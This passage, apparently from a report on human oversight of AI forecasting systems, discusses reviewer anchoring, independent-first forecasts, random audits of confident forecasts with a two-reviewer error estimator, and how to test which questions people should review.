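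A reviewer who anchors moderately on the system's forecast can still provide most of the benefit of review. Suppose the system gives 90%, the reviewer would have given 60% without seeing that forecast, and 60% is the best available probability. If she moves only halfway, to 75%, the excess squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.0225, which is three-quarters of the possible improvement. When the system is right and she is wrong, staying close to its forecast reduces the error she introduces. Anchoring does serious damage when she barely moves, because the organisation then pays for a review that leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

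Showing people the machine's answer also makes their agreement with it less informative. Suppose the first person in the two-person procedure sees the machine's answer and adopts it half the time. If each person is 70% accurate and the machine is 80% accurate, the procedure's improvement over the machine falls from 2.6 points to 1.3, because half the questions are closed without an independent check.

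The usual remedy is to have the reviewer write down a forecast before she sees the system's, then revise it. Berger and colleagues cite studies that used this order to reduce both kinds of misplaced trust. The manager should keep both of the reviewer's forecasts. The first shows what she knew independently, and the change shows how much the system influenced her. She can have the system's sources from the start, which saves her the search, but its written reasoning may anchor her as much as its probability would.

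Tiwari and colleagues' language models also contributed less after seeing an existing forecast, so a builder who uses a second model as a reviewer should hide the first model's forecast from it too.

### Auditing confident forecasts

If people review only uncertain forecasts, nobody will check a forecast of 95% until the question resolves, and even then a miss may look like bad luck. A manager can send reviewers a random sample of the confident forecasts to find mistakes earlier.

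Suppose a system makes 400 confident forecasts in a quarter, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, such as reading about the wrong company. An audit of 40 chosen at random has about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 20, but on average it will include only two. The audit can therefore reveal a problem but will usually miss most of the bad forecasts. If both mistakes came from questions where the system found only one source, the reviewer could then check all the other confident forecasts with a single source. Even if an audit of 60 forecasts finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

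Audits can also measure excess error without waiting for outcomes. It is tempting to square the gap between the system's forecast and the reviewer's, but this counts the reviewer's mistakes against the system. If the system is exactly right and reviewers typically miss by 10 points, the squared gap averages 0.01. With two reviewers who work separately and give $h_1$ and $h_2$, the analyst can use

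$$(p-h_1)(p-h_2)$$

instead. If their mistakes are independent and don't lean in one direction, the average of this product over many questions equals the system's average excess error, $(p-p^*)^2$. For a forecast of 95% and reviewers at 80% and 70%, it is $0.15 \times 0.25 = 0.0375$. Near 100%, reviewers have more room to be too low than too high, so a small positive average may only reflect their own caution.

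A manager must choose the forecasts to audit at random for the results to apply to all of them. She can still audit important questions more often, say half of them and a tenth of the rest, if she counts each audited important forecast twice and each other audited forecast ten times when she calculates the average. She should also mix the audited forecasts with the uncertain ones and not tell reviewers which are which, because reviewers may look less hard at a question they know is a routine check.

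### Testing the division of work

None of the four studies above sent forecasting questions to people based on a system's uncertainty and then scored the result. Raghu and colleagues came closest, but they worked with medical images. The most relevant forecasting result comes from Halawi and colleagues, who found that the crowd improved on the system only where the crowd was confident. This is a reason not to choose questions by uncertainty alone, though the system was weak and the finding concerns the crowd's uncertainty rather than the system's.

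An inexpensive test would use questions that skilled people and a system have both forecast without seeing each other's answers. The analyst replaces the system's forecasts with the human ones on the fifth of questions with the highest predicted error, then compares the resulting score with the score from replacing a random fifth. She can test any other rule for choosing questions on the same data. The 99 questions that Metaculus's Pros and bots shared in spring 2026 would suit this test, but a fifth of them is only about 20 questions.

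Such a test would miss two effects of a real handover. People with fewer questions can spend longer on each, and people who see the system's forecast may anchor on it. To include both effects, a manager would have to randomly divide reviewers' hours among questions chosen by predicted error, by estimated gain, and at random. The manager would need about 540 reviewed questions in each group to detect a difference of 0.05 in average gain between two groups, if the scores varied as much as in the example of 90% against 60%.
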